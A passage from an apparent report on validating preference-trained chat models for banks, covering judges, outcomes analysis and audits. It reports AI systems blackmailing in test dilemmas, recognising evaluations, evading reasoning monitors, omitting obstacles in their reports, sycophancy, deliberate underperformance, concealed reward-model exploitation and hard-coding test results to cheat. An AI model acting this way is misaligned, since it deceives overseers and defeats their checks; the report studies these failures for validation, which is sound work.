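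The researchers wrote thousands of similar dilemmas and trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved properly. Misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. Choosing transcripts by their scores from Anthropic's RLHF preference model worked even worse, and the researchers think those scores were a poor measure of behaviour in such situations. Training on transcripts that explained the reasons for behaving well reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%.

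Training on cases like the test improved results on the test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call the approach risky because it makes the problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

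In the same research, training a model on conversations in which it advised users about their own ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on the test just as much, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The model also did better in an audit. Most of these experiments trained models on good examples to imitate rather than on preference data, so they are only indirect evidence about preference training.

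A bank that sends its test questions to the vendor should keep a second set that the vendor never sees. Suppose the assistant promises a waiver in none of its replies to the shared questions but in 6% of its replies to the private ones. Unless the private questions were harder, the vendor has probably fixed the assistant's replies to the shared questions without fixing its general tendency to promise waivers.

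### Models that recognise a test

Private questions are less useful if the model can recognise a test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports OpenAI's findings on the models it released in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Both new models were also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time.

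OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had already warned of the earlier model that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also described cases in which the model reasoned about how OpenAI would grade it.

A critical post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, describes a test in which OpenAI gave models difficult hacking problems and hid a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding software. GPT-6 Astra never tried to take the shortcut, but in at least half of the runs it reasoned about how it would be graded. The result therefore cannot show whether it behaved well because of its training or because it had recognised the trap.

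Recognising a test mainly affects how a model conducts itself, such as whether the assistant flatters a borrower or leaves out bad news. It would not help a model give the correct late fee if the model lacks that information. The evidence comes from models doing technical work, and nobody has shown that a chat model treats real borrowers worse than test ones.

A bank is well placed to check whether an assistant behaves the same way in tests as in live use. It can build tests from real borrowers' messages, with names and account numbers changed, send them through the same channel as live messages, and compare the replies with live transcripts. If the assistant made promises in 5 of 500 test replies and in 20 of 500 live replies to similar messages, a gap that large would rarely arise by chance.

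### What good tests can catch

Defenders of testing can point out that people found nearly all of these failures by testing. Wen and colleagues caught the misleading answers because they had an answer key. Anthropic's audits found what its narrower test had missed. OpenAI's staff sensed the problem with GPT-4o before launch, and the company's monitoring confirmed it within days of release. Developers have also improved their tests since 2025, and the advanced models' resistance to false claims suggests that some of this effort has worked.

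This is strong evidence that testing can work, but the tests that worked relied on a known answer, a separate audit, or an expert who did more than report whether users were happy. A bank has known answers for facts such as fees and due dates, but for tone it has only people's opinions, and a model trained on opinions may have learned how to win approval.

Staged release, in which a bank first offers the assistant to a small group, also depends on someone recognising a bad reply. Suppose the assistant makes a serious mistake in 1 reply in 1,000. If staff review 3,000 replies and recognise every mistake, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they accept 70% of wrong replies, as the readers did after the model was trained on general preferences, the chance falls to about 59%. Staff would do better to check fewer replies carefully against the account records than to skim them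 all.

A bank could also test directly for what Wen and colleagues found. After each update from the vendor, staff would judge a sample of replies quickly, as they would at work, and then check the same replies against the records with no time limit. A rise in approval without a rise in accuracy would be a warning sign, as would a rise in the share of wrong replies that staff accepted. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise as large as the one from 41% to 65%, the bank would need about 66 wrong replies from each version. If 5% of replies were wrong, it would have to check about 1,300 replies from each version. It would have to check many more if the rise were smaller or the assistant more accurate.

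## Whether outputs can be compared with real outcomes

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve extends outcomes analysis to vendors' models. This analysis is attractive for a preference-trained model because the bank can do it without seeing the vendor's preference data. But much of what a chat model writes has no outcome to compare it with. Staff can count the missed-payment assistant's wrong replies only if a record shows the right reply.

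### Which uses have an outcome

*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) draws on experience of validating generative AI at financial institutions. It advises validators to define what counts as correct, incomplete or unsafe for each use before choosing a measure, and to consider whether a known right answer is available. The table sorts some bank uses in this way, but the sorting is an inference because the agencies have not published their own.

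| Use | What the bank can compare the output with | When |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a borrower's income from a payslip | The payslip | The same day |
| Labelling a letter as a request for hardship help | A trained employee's label | The same day, though employees may disagree |
| Estimating whether a company will default | Whether it defaulted | A year or more later |
| Telling a borrower the late fee | The fee the bank charged | Within days or weeks |
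| Deciding how frankly to describe the consequences of not paying | People's opinions | No later event settles it |
| Drafting an internal memo | Usually only the opinion of whoever asked for it | No later event settles it |

Sometimes the bank can check only part of the assistant's reply against real outcomes. If the assistant says that the late fee will be $25, the bank can check this forecast when it charges the fee. If the assistant says that staff will approve a hardship plan, the bank can compare this with what staff decide. But no later event will show whether the reply was too blunt for someone who had just lost a job.

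### Why approval is not an outcome

A rater's choice is an opinion about a reply, usually formed before anyone has acted on the reply. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve discusses user feedback under model use, as a source of "business insights", rather than under outcomes analysis. Raters' approval probably falls outside the guidance's idea of an outcome. This is an inference, but the phrase "corresponding real-world outcomes" leaves little room for another reading. On that reading, checking a preference-trained model against more approval would not be outcomes analysis, just as asking loan officers whether they liked a default model's forecasts would not test those forecasts against actual defaults.

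People can prefer a model that gives worse outputs. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) reports a laboratory study with 64 participants, who were more satisfied with language models that adopted an extroverted personality and trusted them more, even though those models gave worse advice.

Expert approval isn't a real outcome either, though experts are harder to impress. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Visa had five models sort types of merchant, such as grocers and telemarketers, into five levels of payment risk and explain their ratings. Twenty-six payments experts scored the explanations without knowing which model had written them. The researchers then compared the models' ratings with four years of data on fraud, refunds and disputed payments, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when two orderings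 match perfectly.

| Model | Experts' score out of 10 | Correlation with actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.88 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.81 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.20 | 0.69 |
| Grok 4 | 8.05 | 0.61 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 7.73 | 0.49 |

The experts rated GPT-5.1 almost as highly as Claude, but GPT-5.1's risk levels matched the transactions less well than Gemini's and Grok's did. Each model had chosen only 15 types of merchant, so chance could easily explain the difference in ranking. The experts' scores were still a fair guide, since they agreed with the transactions on the best and worst models, but Visa needed the transactions to know that.

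### Outcomes for the missed-payment assistant

A bank could track complaints, repayment and errors that staff find on review.

A bank should investigate every complaint about its assistant, but it can't treat a low number of complaints as evidence that the assistant is accurate. A borrower who doesn't know that the assistant quoted the wrong fee has no reason to complain, and a sycophantic assistant may receive fewer complaints than an honest one. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta measures the quality of agents that talk to businesses' customers. Luo and Gao reject direct user feedback as the main measure because it can be sparse and come mostly from a small group of users.

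A lender can measure how an automated system affects repayment, a real outcome, by assigning borrowers at random. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied an online lender in China that did this. From a random sample of overdue debts, the lender gave half to AI callers for the first few days and half to human callers throughout. By the fifth day, the AI callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue balance. Human callers then took over all the cases, and the gap fell to 0.8 points by day 30 but narrowed little over the next eleven months. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also 1 to 2 points more likely to be late with each of their next twelve payments.

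The lender's AI followed scripts in a synthetic voice, so these results do not show how a preference-trained assistant would perform. But because borrowers were assigned to callers at random, the two groups were equally short of money on average, and the lender could attribute the difference in repayment to the callers. A bank that only tracked whether its assistant's borrowers repaid could not tell how much the assistant had affected repayment.

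The method needs many borrowers. If 60% of borrowers normally catch up within a month, a bank would need about 9,300 borrowers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 62%. A large lender could reach that number, but a small one might not before the vendor replaced the model.

Higher repayment isn't always better for the borrower, either. The scripts that Choi and colleagues studied could suggest borrowing from family or friends and mention that the lender might contact the borrower's parents or co-workers. A developer can also train a model directly for repayment. *Everyone is unique* (2026) presents DebtGPT, a debt-collection agent trained with preference optimisation to improve both long-term recovery and the user's experience. If a vendor had trained the assistant this way, a bank would need to measure outcomes besides repayment, such as whether borrowers who qualified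 for a hardship plan joined one.

Errors found on review are probably the most useful of the three, because staff can find them even when the borrower never complained. Luo and Gao also separate failures of the model from gaps in the business's own information, and a bank could do the same. If the assistant quotes last year's fee because nobody updated the fee schedule, the bank has found a real error but learned nothing about the vendor's training.

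### How well LLM judges agree with people

Staff can't check every conversation, so a bank may use an LLM judge to look for errors. Payzun and colleagues consider such judges useful for open-ended answers but warn against treating them as a source of truth. An LLM judge's verdicts are predictions of what a careful reviewer would decide, not outcomes, and the bank has to find out how often those predictions are wrong.

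LLM judges can agree with people about preferences about as often as people agree with each other. *Fund2Persona* (2026) compared LLM judges with five finance professionals and ten people who had investment experience. Given two pieces of personal financial advice, the judge and the person preferred the same one 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They chose the same best commentary on a fund 52.7% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. This was a pilot with 150 decisions per task, and it did not test whether the advice was right.

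Judges also tend to give higher scores than experts do. In the Visa study, the five models scored their own and one another's explanations, and their scores averaged 0.46 points higher than the experts'. Hiding the models' names reduced this gap only to 0.43. The gap varied widely between judges. GPT-5.1 scored its own explanations within 0.01 points of the experts' average, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own 1.14 points too high.

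Outside finance, *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 gave a favourable verdict in 43% of the cases that most human annotators had judged unfavourably. Adding one sentence that told the model to be conservative raised its agreement with people from 0.40 to 0.48 on Cohen's kappa. GPT-5.5 reached 0.59, and expert annotators reached 0.72 with each other. Newer models may do better, but a bank would have to measure agreement on its own conversations.

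Payzun and colleagues list other weaknesses. Judges may reward length, politeness, confident references and fluent writing, and several judges may agree on a wrong answer because they share the same weakness. Preference training can encourage an assistant to write in similar ways. A judge could therefore give a high score to a warm, confident reply that promises to waive a late fee, for the same reason that the assistant learned to write it.

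Luo and Gao's experience shows that a poor judge can go unnoticed for a long time. Meta had used its panel of judges for more than a year, and tests of the panel's parts had looked acceptable, before the company first audited the whole system on live conversations. Luo and Gao score a judge by taking the share of real failures it flags and subtracting the share of good conversations it flags by mistake, so a perfect judge scores 1 and one that flags at random scores 0. In the audit, the panel scored −0.022 at detecting failures of the model, no better than chance.

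After repeated audits and revisions, the score rose to 0.55, compared with 0.61 for human reviewers under the same criteria. The researchers changed many things at once, so nobody can say which change helped, and they studied only one company's agents. They found that people and judges made different mistakes. In both reported settings, reviews were most accurate when a person and a judge assessed each conversation independently and a second person settled any disagreement.

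### What a judge's errors do to a failure rate

Even a fairly good judge can give a misleading picture when failures are rare. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relationship, which for failures is:

reported rate = (share of failures caught × true rate) + (share of good answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

Suppose the assistant fails in 2% of 10,000 conversations, and the judge catches 80% of failures but wrongly flags 5% of good answers.

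| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Good answers | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 6.5% of conversations as failures, more than three times the true rate, and only about a quarter of those flags are correct. It is much less useful for measuring how well the assistant works than for filtering conversations for review, because staff who read the 650 flagged conversations will find 160 of the 200 failures.

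*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends working backwards from the reported rate:

true rate = (reported rate − share wrongly flagged) / (share caught − share wrongly flagged)

Here that gives (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 2%, which is the correct rate. But the bank has to estimate the judge's error rates from a sample that people have checked. If staff put the share of good answers wrongly flagged at 6% instead of 5%, the corrected failure rate falls from 2% to 0.7%. At 7%, it becomes negative. To measure the share wrongly flagged to within one percentage point, staff would have to check about 1,800 good answers.

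*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction can make comparisons between two models badly wrong if the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose a vendor's update halves the assistant's failures to 1% but also changes its style, so that the judge wrongly flags 6% of good answers. The reported rate rises from 6.5% to 6.7%, and the bank might reject an update that improved the assistant. The bank therefore needs people to check a fresh sample after each major update, which reduces the savings from using the judge.

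### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

Some failures are serious even if they almost never happen, such as telling a borrower to ignore a court letter. Payzun and colleagues warn that averages can hide such failures and want validators to report the worst cases separately, but a sample may not include any of these rare failures.

If the true failure rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With 300 conversations and a failure rate of 1%, this chance is about 5%. A bank that checks 300 conversations and finds no failures can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. If the assistant handles a million conversations a year, there could still be up to about 10,000 failures a year.

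To bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000, staff would have to check about 30,000 conversations without finding a failure. If reviewers or judges miss a fifth of failures, the bank needs a quarter more conversations. It can't reach that number by repeating the same questions. Suppose the 300 tests consist of 30 messages sent ten times each, and the assistant always treats a given message the same way. The bank then has only 30 independent results, and even with no failures among them, the limit would be nearly 10%.

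Staff can also look for failures where they expect them, such as in messages that mention courts or eviction. They are then more likely to find some, but the results no longer give the failure rate for all conversations.

### Checking labels without human labels

A bank may also use a language model to label text, such as marking borrowers' letters as hardship requests. Staff would normally check a sample of the labels, but people tire and disagree. *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026) proposes a check that needs no human labels. It is a Federal Reserve staff paper and gives its author's views, not the Board's.

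The idea is that a good label should help to recreate the text. The model labels a passage, for example as negative. It then writes many new passages with that label, in a similar style and on a similar subject, and software measures how close each one is in meaning to the original. The software sets the threshold for similarity by repeating the comparison with one of the model's own passages in place of the original. The label fails if the original passage's similarity falls in the lowest 5% of these results.

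Hansen adds two checks to stop the model from simply agreeing with itself. When the model labels the passages it has written, it must assign the intended label at least 90% of the time. Passages written for different labels must also differ clearly in meaning.

Hansen tried the method with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 200 sentences from financial news that people had already labelled as positive, neutral or negative for investors. The two checks removed 34 sentences, leaving these results:

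| Sentences | Labels that passed Hansen's test | Labels that matched the human ones |
|---|---|---|
| All annotators had agreed | 82% | 92% |
| Only 50–66% had agreed | 68% | 65% |

Despite the similar totals, the test did not clearly separate labels that people accepted from labels that they rejected. Among the sentences on which all annotators had agreed, the model's label matched theirs 77 times, and 64 of those labels (83%) passed. It contradicted theirs seven times, and five of those labels (71%) passed too, though seven sentences are too few to prove much. Hansen's explanation is that the model sometimes noticed what people had missed. For example, it marked a sentence about €30 million of restructuring costs as negative, while the annotators had called it neutral. That is plausible, but the test can't establish whether the model or the annotators were right.

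Hansen acknowledges that the test rejects some sensible labels and can't assess labels for text that a model refuses to write, such as hate speech. It would also miss a model that consistently swapped two labels when reading and writing, though Hansen thinks this very unlikely. In smaller trials on five passages, simple labels for sentiment passed every time, but labels for whether a passage was clear or vague failed in three cases.

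A bank could use this method to find doubtful hardship labels for staff to read. This would test consistency but would not be outcomes analysis, because it would not show whether the borrower had lost a job. The method also seems a poor way to check the assistant's tone, since if "clear" is too vague a label to pass reliably, "kind" and "suitably frank" would probably do no better.

### Past outcomes that the model has already read about

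Forecasts can be compared with real outcomes, and back-testing is the usual way to do this without waiting for new ones. This works for a model that predicts loan defaults because its developers can keep the later data out of training. A language model's training text may describe the outcome, in which case the back-test measures recall as well as forecasting ability.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, tested for this by giving Llama 3.3 70B only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asking whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model could also answer "unknown". For Kodak on July 29, 2020, when the price rose as much as 318% after news of a government loan, it gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. Across many companies, it often answered "up" or "down" for dates before its training data ended in December 2023, but almost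 always answered "unknown" for later dates.

They then had the model forecast the next day's return from news headlines. Its forecasts were more accurate for the companies and dates it seemed to remember. A one-standard-deviation increase in their measure of memory strengthened the link between forecast and return by about 32% of its usual size. Memory made no detectable difference to forecasts for 2024, after the training data ended.

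Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, adjusted models' answers to reduce the influence of remembered past prices. For the most affected of five models, this cut the average return in a back-test on 2010–2020 data by 67%. The adjustment made little difference to the three larger models' results for 2025, which the models could not have memorised. *DatedGPT* (2026) compared models trained with and without later data. Later data raised the average return of one model's trading signal from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) and another's from 5.9 to 9.7, but a third family of models showed no gain. The error therefore varies too much for a bank to subtract a standard amount.

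These studies concern shares, so applying them to credit is an inference. A model's training data may well include reports about a retailer that collapsed in 2020, in which case a back-test on that retailer's 2019 accounts would prove little. The data is unlikely to include an ordinary borrower's missed payments, but the model's predictions for that borrower could still draw on information about the pandemic and which industries it hurt.

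A clean test uses only events after the model's training data ended, but Li and colleagues note that this period is usually too short for reliable conclusions. The problem is worse for credit because defaults take time to occur. If a model's training data end in June 2026, the bank can't complete a clean test of twelve-month defaults until at least the middle of 2027, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then.

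### Where outcomes can outweigh a review of the design

Outcomes analysis is strongest when an answer is either right or wrong and staff can check it soon. If a language model reads incomes from payslips, and staff check 3,000 randomly chosen readings against the payslips and find no errors, the bank can be 95% confident that the error rate on similar payslips is below about 0.1%. A full account of the vendor's raters could not give the bank that assurance, and a flaw in the Bradley–Terry model would hardly matter. The same is true of the assistant's statements about fees and due dates, as long as staff repeat the check after each update.

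For credit assessments, defaults could eventually provide equally strong evidence, since they show whether the estimates were right however the model produced them. To collect that evidence, the bank needs a version of the model that doesn't change. It could run an open-weight model on its own computers, record the model's forecasts for a year without acting on them, and then compare them with the defaults. If the vendor won't keep a version available for that long, the bank will have only a back-test, which may be unreliable because the model may remember the outcomes from its training data. The bank will then need to know much more about how the vendor built the model.

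A randomised trial can show whether borrowers who used the assistant repaid more often or joined more hardship plans, but not whether the assistant was right to choose a kind tone over a frank one with a particular borrower. That depends on the model's design, specifically whose preferences the vendor used and what information the raters had.

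## Whether interpretability, benchmarks and vendor evidence can fill the gap

A bank needs other evidence about the missed-payment assistant's design if it can't measure whether the assistant took the right tone with a borrower and the vendor won't share its ratings. SR 26-2 lists interpretability measures and benchmarking as alternatives to theory. These are the obvious place to start, though applying either to a preference-trained model is an inference. Vendors' documents are another possible source.

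### What auditors find inside a model

For a model that predicts loan defaults, an interpretability measure might be a chart showing that the estimated chance of default falls from 5% to 4% as income rises from $40,000 to $50,000. A validator can compare the chart with the theory behind the model. A chat model has no short list of inputs to plot, so researchers study its activations, the numbers it calculates internally while processing text. One tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks these numbers into recurring features that people or other models can label. If a feature labelled "telling readers what they hope to hear" became active whenever the assistant promised a waiver, the validator would have a reason to investigate.

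Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, a fault directly relevant to preference training, and to conceal this aim. Teams of auditors then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. Three of the four teams found the hidden aim, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*. This suggests that skilled auditors can sometimes find out whether a bank's assistant writes whatever a reward model would score highly, but the result comes from four teams and one model. In a similar exercise by Taylor and colleagues (2025), access to the models' replies alone was not enough to identify the models that deliberately underperformed. A bank that licenses a model from a vendor often has only that kind of access.

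Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. The behaviours included flattering users and agreeing with them when they were wrong. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

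| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access it needs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, another auditing agent | Chat | 30.9% |
| Many openings that the model must continue as its own reply | Control over how the reply starts | 51.6% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | Control over the chat format | 53.2% |
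| Many plain passages for the model to continue | Control over the chat format | 58.0% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | The model's internals | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without access to the model's internals, but they require control that a vendor may not allow. Tools that read or altered activations helped mainly with the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. For those models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%.

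Sheshadri and colleagues trained the hardest models on example conversations, then taught them to hide the behaviour using Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, a relative of DPO that learns from answers marked good or bad. Success on these models averaged 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A vendor's chat model also learns from example conversations and from judgements of good and bad answers, so it may resemble the hard models more than the easy ones, although its developer presumably did not train it to conceal anything.

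The planted behaviour closest to sycophancy was deferring to users who are wrong. The agent identified it in 17 of 64 investigations with ordinary chat, and in 41 of 64 when it could read Petri's summaries of multi-turn conversations. But the summaries slightly lowered the agent's overall success, because it relied on them and explored less on its own. A validator looking for sycophancy in the assistant should probably include long conversations, but shouldn't let them replace other tests.

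Good evidence did not always lead the agent to the right conclusion either. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder identified features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Altering activations to increase honesty often made models admit to faults they did not have.

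These success rates probably overstate how useful the agent would be to a bank. A validation report with ten suspicions, one of them correct, would be hard to act on. Every model in the test had a planted fault, so the results don't show how often the agent would report a fault in a sound model. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planted faults may be easier to find than faults that emerge gradually in ordinary training. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and newer agents may do better.

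Developers have become less ambitious about explaining their models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic towards research likely to help safety at once or within about 18 months, including monitoring activations and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. A complete account of a model's mechanisms would have come closest to giving validators a theory of it. They are now more likely to get help with particular failures, such as finding out why the assistant promised a waiver to one borrower.

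Lindsey also writes that alignment training, meant to make a model behave well, often generalises poorly. Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This finding may matter more to a soundness review than any single tool. A vendor that collects ratings on general questions assumes that the behaviour raters liked will carry over to borrowers in arrears. Since a leading developer finds that such assumptions often fail, a validator should treat this one as unproven until tests on messages about missed payments support it.

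### How much explanation is enough?

American supervisors have set no clear standard for explaining a chat model. The Federal Reserve mentions interpretability measures in one clause of SR 26-2 and doesn't define them. Canada's OSFI also doesn't specify how much explanation is required. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC's framework for examiners, AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations, but its opacity may make it harder to explain an outcome or notice a breach.

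Vendors have an interest in a flexible standard. Google's *Generative AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions* (2024), written with the Alliance for Innovative Regulation, asked regulators to consider outcome-based evaluation and grounding alongside explainability. Grounding means tying a model's answers to reliable sources. The request is sensible when the assistant states a late fee, because a validator can trace the fee to the bank's schedule without explaining the model's activations. But grounding can't explain why the assistant was reassuring instead of frank, because no document contains the right tone.

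A bank can also reduce how much it needs to explain. *Responsible Innovation* (Tavasoli, Sharbaf and Madani, 2025) recommends using fixed rules for decisions where compliance is critical and a language model to interpret text. Ordinary software could look up the borrower's fee and insert it into the reply, and the model would write only the surrounding sentences. Anyone could then explain the figure, though the tone and the choice of what else to mention would remain unexplained.

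### What a reward-model score predicts

In SR 26-2, benchmarking means comparing a model with other models. AI researchers also call a fixed set of test questions a benchmark, and some of these benchmarks test reward models. A vendor could give a bank its reward model's score on such a benchmark without revealing a single rating.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts covering subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the model must score the one good answer above three others, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Some of the factual prompts come with answers containing subtle errors that the researchers had requested. The top model scored 84.1 out of 100 overall and 84.6 on factual accuracy, so it ranked an inaccurate answer first in about 15% of the factual cases.

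A small part of the test uses prompts with several correct answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be wider than the spread among the right ones. Suppose three acceptable replies to a borrower score 2.6, 2.3 and 2.0, and a reply with the wrong fee scores 1.9. The ranking is right, but the spread among the acceptable replies is 0.6 and the gap to the wrong one is only 0.1. With β at 0.1, the exact solution to the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of the highest-scoring acceptable reply over the lowest by about 400, but the odds of the lowest acceptable reply over the wrong one by only 2.7. Training would therefore do far more to change the assistant's style than to correct its fees. A validator could check for this with just a few scores.

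Malik and colleagues also examined whether reward models with higher benchmark scores lead to better answers in use. In one experiment, a language model wrote 16 answers to each question and a reward model picked the best. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between the benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87, out of a maximum of 1. This is useful evidence if the bank's software has the assistant draft five replies and sends the one with the highest score. However, most of the tasks had checkable answers, and none involved comforting someone who had lost a job.

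A reward model's benchmark score predicted much less about the results of RLHF. The researchers trained the same starting model with 17 different reward models. Most reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced language models of similar quality. Results were much worse when the reward model came from a different family than the language model or was trained on different kinds of prompts, even for some of the highest-scoring reward models. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good score is necessary for strong RLHF training but "not sufficient".

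A low score should therefore worry a validator, but a high one is only weak evidence about the finished assistant. Malik and colleagues also limited the benchmark to tests with right and wrong answers because preferences are subjective, and a bank can already check many such answers itself.

### When two models agree

The other kind of benchmarking compares the assistant with a second model. A bank could ask both whether each of 1,000 borrowers qualifies for a hardship plan and take agreement as a sign of accuracy. Agreement is weaker evidence when the models make the same mistakes. In this table, each model gives the wrong answer for 10% of the borrowers.

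| Overlap in mistakes | How often the models agree | How often they are wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Only by chance | 82% | 1.2% |
| Eight in ten mistakes shared | 96% | 8.3% |
| All mistakes shared | 100% | 10% |

The two models agree most often when their agreement provides the least evidence. A bank that saw agreement rise from 82% to 96% might think both models had improved, although neither had.

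Language models may make the same mistakes for many reasons. Judging by their names, nine of the 21 top reward models that Malik and colleagues list were built from Meta's Llama models, and seven came from one developer, Skywork. Malik and colleagues also find that in some subjects, such as mathematics, a reward model's quality depends largely on the model it was built from. The Federal Reserve treats reliance on common assumptions, data or methods as a source of aggregate risk, the risk that several models go wrong together. For the same reason, agreement between related models is weaker evidence that either is sound.

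Disagreement is more useful than agreement because when two models disagree about a question with a single right answer, at least one must be wrong. Staff could first check the borrowers on whom the models disagree. They should still check a random sample of the others, because checking only the disagreements would miss every mistake the models share.

### What a vendor will show the bank

System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, are useful mainly for learning about weaknesses. Lindsey cites Anthropic's card for its latest models, according to which Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A bank that planned to supervise its assistant by reading its written reasoning would want to know this. But developers choose what to test, and a card about a general-purpose model is unlikely to cover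 missed payments.

Some developers also publish specifications of how their models should behave. Anthropic issued one for Claude, which it calls a constitution, in January 2026. A validator can turn a specification into tests. If the specification requires honesty even when the truth is unwelcome, staff can check whether the assistant tells borrowers about fees they would rather not hear about. A failed test would be a clear finding. The specification shows only what the developer intended, and raters may have rewarded something else.

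Data labels could help with provenance. Crosman (2026), in *Do banks need a nutrition label for their AI model data?*, reported in September that an idea for describing data and its sources, from an industry group called the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, was starting to catch on. For a preference-trained model, a label would need to treat ratings as a separate kind of data. Even then, a validator could not tell from the name of the company that supplied the raters whether their instructions put kindness or accuracy first.

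Banks can require more from vendors by contract, but they may be asking for other things. For models that run in a public cloud, Tavasoli and colleagues recommend contract terms on security standards, where the vendor keeps data, and business continuity. Banks need all of these, but none concerns how the vendor trained the model. A bank could also require the raters' instructions, a summary of the reward model's errors, and advance notice of retraining. A large bank is more likely to get these than a small one.

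The table matches this evidence to the parts of a soundness review. The entries are a judgement of what a typical bank could obtain in late 2026, though some vendors will share more.

| Part of the review | What the bank can obtain | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | A published specification | Evidence that training achieved it in conversations about debt |
| Known limits | A system card | Results for the bank's own task |
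| Sources of data | A label, if the vendor provides one | Whether the data suit borrowers in arrears |
| Preference data | Public datasets, for a few open models | The raters, their instructions, individual ratings and deletions |
| Reward model | Benchmark scores, for some open models | Its errors on the finished assistant's replies |
| Choice of method | Occasional research papers | The alternatives the vendor tried and why it rejected them |
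| Later changes | Release notes, or notice under the contract | What changed in the ratings and rewards |

The largest gaps concern the preference data and the reward model, which are also where the technical objections to preference training are strongest. Developers can publish both. Malik and colleagues ran their experiments with Tülu 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose preference data anyone can download. A bank that used such a model could read the ratings and count how many concerned debt, but it would probably have to accept a less capable assistant than commercial vendors offer.

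Regulators have proposed both tighter and looser treatment of vendors that share little information. On September 11, 2026, they proposed closer supervision of the companies that run banks' core systems, noting that these companies sometimes give banks little transparency (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*). On the same day, the banking agencies and the credit union regulator proposed looser guidance on third parties in general. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that a bank could decide that other factors make up for information a financial technology firm may not be permitted to share.

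This guidance might apply to a bank's AI vendor, though that is an inference. If it does, the bank would have to decide what makes up for missing preference data. Good test results on fees could reasonably substitute for information about how raters judged fees, but not for information about whose idea of kindness the assistant had learned. The guidance isn't final, and Newsroom America's *OCC and Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Guidance* (2026) gives December 16 as the new deadline for comments.

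### When the vendor updates the model

A validation report describes one version of a model. The Federal Reserve says in SR 26-2 that the timing and frequency of validation depend on how often and how much a model changes. Even a modest-sounding change to a chat model can invalidate earlier findings. Malik and colleagues' training experiments suggest that a vendor could keep the same reward model and preference data, replace the underlying language model, and get a noticeably different assistant. The bank's notes on the raters would still be correct, but they would no longer show how the ratings had affected the model in use.

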